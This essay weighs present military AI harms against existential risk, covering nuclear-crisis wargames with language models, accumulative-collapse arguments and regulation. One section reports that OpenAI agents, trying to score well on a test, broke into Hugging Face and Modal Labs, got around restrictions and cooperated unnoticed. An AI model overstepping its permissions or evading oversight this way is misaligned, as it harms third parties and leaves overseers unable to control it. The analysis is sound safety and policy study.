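Weak accountability makes both present harms and the risks of superintelligence harder to correct. The US military says it has no way of knowing whether it used AI in particular air strikes, and outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon is keeping to its contract with OpenAI. Meanwhile, a few companies and officials make decisions that affect everyone else. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving private companies so much power over the future, whether or not AI leads to extinction.

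*The AI Risk Spectrum* calls such causes "risk amplifiers" and lists racing, accidents, corporate indifference, failures to cooperate and the difficulty of predicting what AI will be able to do. Reducing any of them should help with both present harms and catastrophes. But a shared cause doesn't prove that small harms lead to large ones. Showing that they do requires describing the steps in between.

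### From fast targeting to a nuclear crisis

One such path starts with the decision-support systems that armies already use. Hehir warns that software could invent part of an intelligence assessment, the error could lead to a targeting recommendation, and an officer could approve that recommendation within seconds. She is especially worried about regions where nuclear powers confront each other.

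The US military has planned to connect this kind of software to its nuclear forces. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy for a network that gathers information from every part of the armed forces and uses AI to help commanders interpret it. One of the strategy's five lines of effort brings nuclear command and communications into the network. That does not mean AI would launch missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president can keep that promise and still rely on software to learn what is happening.

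Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours are fighting over a border, and one moves its missile launchers out of their base to protect them. The other country's software combines satellite images with intercepted messages, reports that a nuclear attack is probably coming, and recommends destroying the launchers with conventional missiles. A general who has approved dozens of its recommendations that week approves this one too. The first country sees an attack on its nuclear forces and must decide whether to use its remaining weapons or risk losing them. The crisis escalates this far even though people make every decision and the software is far from superintelligent.

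Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to decide, provided their rivals don't use AI to strike faster. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. If analysts need ten minutes to assess a warning, a leader has 20 minutes to decide. Software that does the analysts' work in two minutes would increase that to 28. But if a rival uses AI to prepare an attack that gives only 15 minutes' warning, the leader has 13 minutes, even with the faster software.

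Time to think mattered in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. Good software might also have classified the alarm as false, but software that confirmed it with high confidence would have made it harder for him to disagree.

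Training may help officers resist such pressure. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the US Military Academy with the general public, finds that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. It also notes that reducing this bias does not automatically correct algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Some of the risk also comes from senior commanders, because even a well-trained officer can do little if commanders allow 20 seconds for each decision.

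### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can't stage a real nuclear crisis to see what AI would advise, so they have tested language models in simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one model at a time played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

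All five models escalated at first, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and all built up their armed forces although they could have disarmed. In that peaceful scenario GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and about one in 500 of its actions was a nuclear attack. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and companies have since replaced all these models.

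Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than for destroying a country. The 30 possible actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when losing. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

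Models launched all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini, in one game, chose to. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulates accidents replaced its choice with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline was the turn on which a losing side's defeat became final, so GPT-5.2 was reacting to imminent defeat and not to a shortage of thinking time. Its behaviour therefore doesn't confirm that leaders with less time to think are more dangerous. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the others, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

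His instructions probably also encouraged aggression. In some scenarios he told a leader that an opportunity might not come again, and he gave one leader a reputation for being unpredictable. A model that presses its advantage after reading this may just be playing the role it was given.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less escalation. They gave eight models single questions with fixed answers, based on 151 scenarios, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats made up about 8 to 22 per cent of responses, depending on the model. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of responses when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues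 don't call this bias, since some countries' real policies rely more on nuclear threats than others' do.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from how the researchers set them up. One reason is that a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include a nuclear attack. The rest of the difference may come from playing to win against an opponent who retaliates.

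The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once could not know whether the model would give the same answer again.

Some evidence suggests that users can make models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small model, Mistral 7B, to repeat the peaceful scenario from Rivera's experiment. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random reduced the score by 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

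The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, which still escalated to some extent. Instructions can also make a model escalate more. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that a country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and attacks rose by 8.3 percentage points. An official in a real crisis might well write similar sentences. Consistent answers are not always safe either. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

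Some of the models' apparent hostility in the arms-control questions came from the format of the test. Gemini refused to cooperate 69 per cent of the time when it had to choose between cooperating and refusing. But when Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

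None of these studies can show what a government would do with a model's advice. A president might ignore it, and a real system would have different instructions and access to secret information. A better experiment would give similar groups of officers the same crisis, let only some groups consult a model, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues also call for research on how people and models work together, and for comparisons with human experts, which their own study lacks.

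### Can small harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Present harms could lead to disaster without a nuclear crisis. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" scenario, in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. This collapse would count as an existential catastrophe even if many people survived, because the term covers both extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive.

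Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust everything they see. Governments watch their citizens constantly, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and most homes are full of devices that hackers can control. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to fix.

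Unlike a takeover, this doesn't require an AI to have a goal of its own or abilities far beyond those of humans. The damage comes from many systems in different parts of society, and the final shock may be one that a healthier society would have survived.

An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

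Her argument depends on whether societies can repair damage as fast as it occurs. Suppose AI reduces a society's resilience by 5 points out of 100 each year, and the society repairs a fifth of its accumulated damage each year. The total damage levels off at 25 points, and life goes on in a worse state. If the society repairs only 4 per cent of the damage each year, the total passes 100 points after about 40 years. So someone who holds the accumulative view has to show that AI both does harm and weakens courts, elections, news organisations and other means of correcting mistakes. That is plausible for disinformation and surveillance, but much less so for higher electricity bills.

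The idea is still useful because many rules apply to each harm separately. Hehir gives an example from the laws of war, which require an army to weigh civilian harm against military need for each strike. A strike that kills ten civilians may be lawful, so an army that used AI to carry out 1,000 such strikes in a day could kill 10,000 civilians without breaking the rule. Kasirzadeh has the same concern about AI in general, and wants networks of regulators to watch for harms that reinforce each other across parts of society.

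*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which also deals with slow routes to catastrophe, places her idea alongside the "whimper" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2002, in which gradual development wears away humanity's core values. Such theories let someone work on present harms and existential risk together. But they also contain a forecast, because nobody can observe today that a future collapse would be irreversible.

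### The break-in at Hugging Face

Both groups cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without authorisation while trying to do well on a test. The agents also hacked Modal Labs.

People who focus on present harms see the break-in as the result of a company running a dangerous experiment carelessly and harming other companies. They can hold the company responsible without knowing whether the agents "wanted" anything. Newport's charge of negligence and Kaplan's view that the break-in was a bug both fit this reading.

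People who fear loss of control see the same facts as an early version of what they have been predicting. The agents got around restrictions, cooperated without permission and pursued their goal in a way their makers had not intended. Their makers also failed to notice, and more capable agents might be able to hide their actions from the victims too.

These readings are compatible. OpenAI may have been negligent, and its negligence may also be evidence of how companies will treat more dangerous systems. The remaining disagreement is about whether better security can keep up as agents improve.

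### What both groups can support

Independent testing is the easiest measure to agree on. Hehir wants armies to verify a system's reliability and review it legally and ethically before using it. People who fear extinction want outsiders to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. But they would start testing earlier, because the break-in by OpenAI's agents happened during a test. A rule that applied only before a product's release would not have prevented it, so testers also need secure places to work.

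Incident reporting would help both groups learn from failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Regulators could use such records to find products that keep injuring people, and researchers could look for small failures that might become dangerous in a stronger model. But a company can report only what it notices, so a reporting law also has to protect outsiders and employees who discover problems. Armies may also keep their worst incidents secret.

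Liability works better against smaller harms than against catastrophes. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so it has no greater financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than a $100 billion one. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability could still discourage the carelessness that makes a catastrophe more likely, but it can't be the main protection against one. Liability also does little for victims of air strikes, who can seldom sue the army responsible.

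The two concerns overlap most in the case for limiting autonomous weapons. Hehir argues for binding rules that keep people in control and make someone responsible for every targeting decision. She wants them because civilians are already dying in wars and because autonomous systems could start or escalate a conflict by accident. She mentions that the Future of Life Institute, which also wants a ban on superintelligence, has long campaigned for such rules. She thinks the rules would still be needed if the technology improved, because a weapon that can reliably tell one person from another would also be useful for assassinations.

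Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help design such agreements, and they think the field's attention to superintelligence may leave immediate military risks unaddressed. The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union illustrates the work involved. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Until someone does, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries could begin by sharing information about their military AI, without yet agreeing to limit it.

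### A ban on uses or a pause in training?

Even if governments met every demand of the coalition that wants AI out of the kill chain, companies could keep training more powerful models for other customers. Someone who expects those models to escape human control would think the greatest danger had not been addressed.

A pause in training has the opposite weakness, because it might not help people in Gaza or Iran now. Lavender did not need a frontier model, and armies could keep using Maven with the models they already have. A pause might even increase present harms for a while, because companies that couldn't train new models might put more effort into selling their existing ones, including to armies.

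Governments could act on both concerns, but officials and campaigners would still have to decide where to start. An inspector who knows how to examine a data centre can't necessarily judge whether a military officer had enough time to check a target. Kasirzadeh thinks the first of her two scenarios, a sudden takeover, requires central control, with international monitoring and strict rules for the most advanced AI, while the second, accumulating harms, requires many regulators who know their own sectors. She would combine the two approaches.

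If a government licensed only two or three companies to build frontier models, it would have fewer places to watch, but it would also give those companies, and the officials who supervised them, much more power. People who fear a single catastrophic accident may accept this concentration of power, while people who already object to the power of technology companies may see it as the outcome they are trying to prevent.

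The two groups may want different things from the AI. Someone who fears loss of control wants a model that people can always correct, while someone who has read about Lavender may be more afraid of a model that does exactly what an army tells it to do. A model that refused unlawful orders would reassure the second person, but the first might worry that it would refuse other orders too.

### Who should lead?

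The two concerns conflict most sharply over people who fear AI and still want to build it first. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written a 19,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, including engineered viruses, swarms of armed drones and a global dictatorship. According to Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, he still wants democracies to form an "entente" that develops powerful AI before autocracies do. He thinks it is important to supply AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and that even fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in defending democracy.

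Current Affairs replies that this plan would create a security dilemma with China, and compares the result to the rival blocs that turned a local conflict into the First World War. It also argues that Amodei asks the wrong question about China, because how a government treats its own citizens does not determine whether it will attack other countries. In the magazine's view, the United States has a far worse record of attacking other countries than China does. The magazine adds that an arms race would be very profitable for Anthropic.

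The distinction between repression and aggression is a good one, and Americans who want their country to lead should explain why other countries ought to trust it. But the magazine goes too far when it calls China a "far more rational and trustworthy actor", since China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. A government's past conduct is also a poor guide to what it would do with much greater power. If neither country can be trusted with a decisive lead, the criticism is a better argument for an agreement between them than for letting China win.

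The same disagreement exists among companies, since by Coxon's account people at Anthropic race for a similar reason. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave AI companies in the summer of 2025 for their preparations against existential risk. Anthropic received the highest grade, a D. The institute is a campaign group with demanding standards, but its grades suggest that even the most careful company may not be careful enough.

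Whether a careful company should join the race depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose a reckless company has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a careful one has a 5 per cent chance. If the careful company stays out, the reckless one wins and the risk is 15 per cent. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 10 per cent. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and increases each one's risk by half, the average goes back to 15 per cent, so joining doesn't reduce the risk.

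This calculation also leaves out how people use the careful company's products in the meantime. American forces used Claude to rank targets for air strikes in Iran. Someone concerned mainly with the people under those strikes will care little that Anthropic worries more than its rivals about superintelligence.
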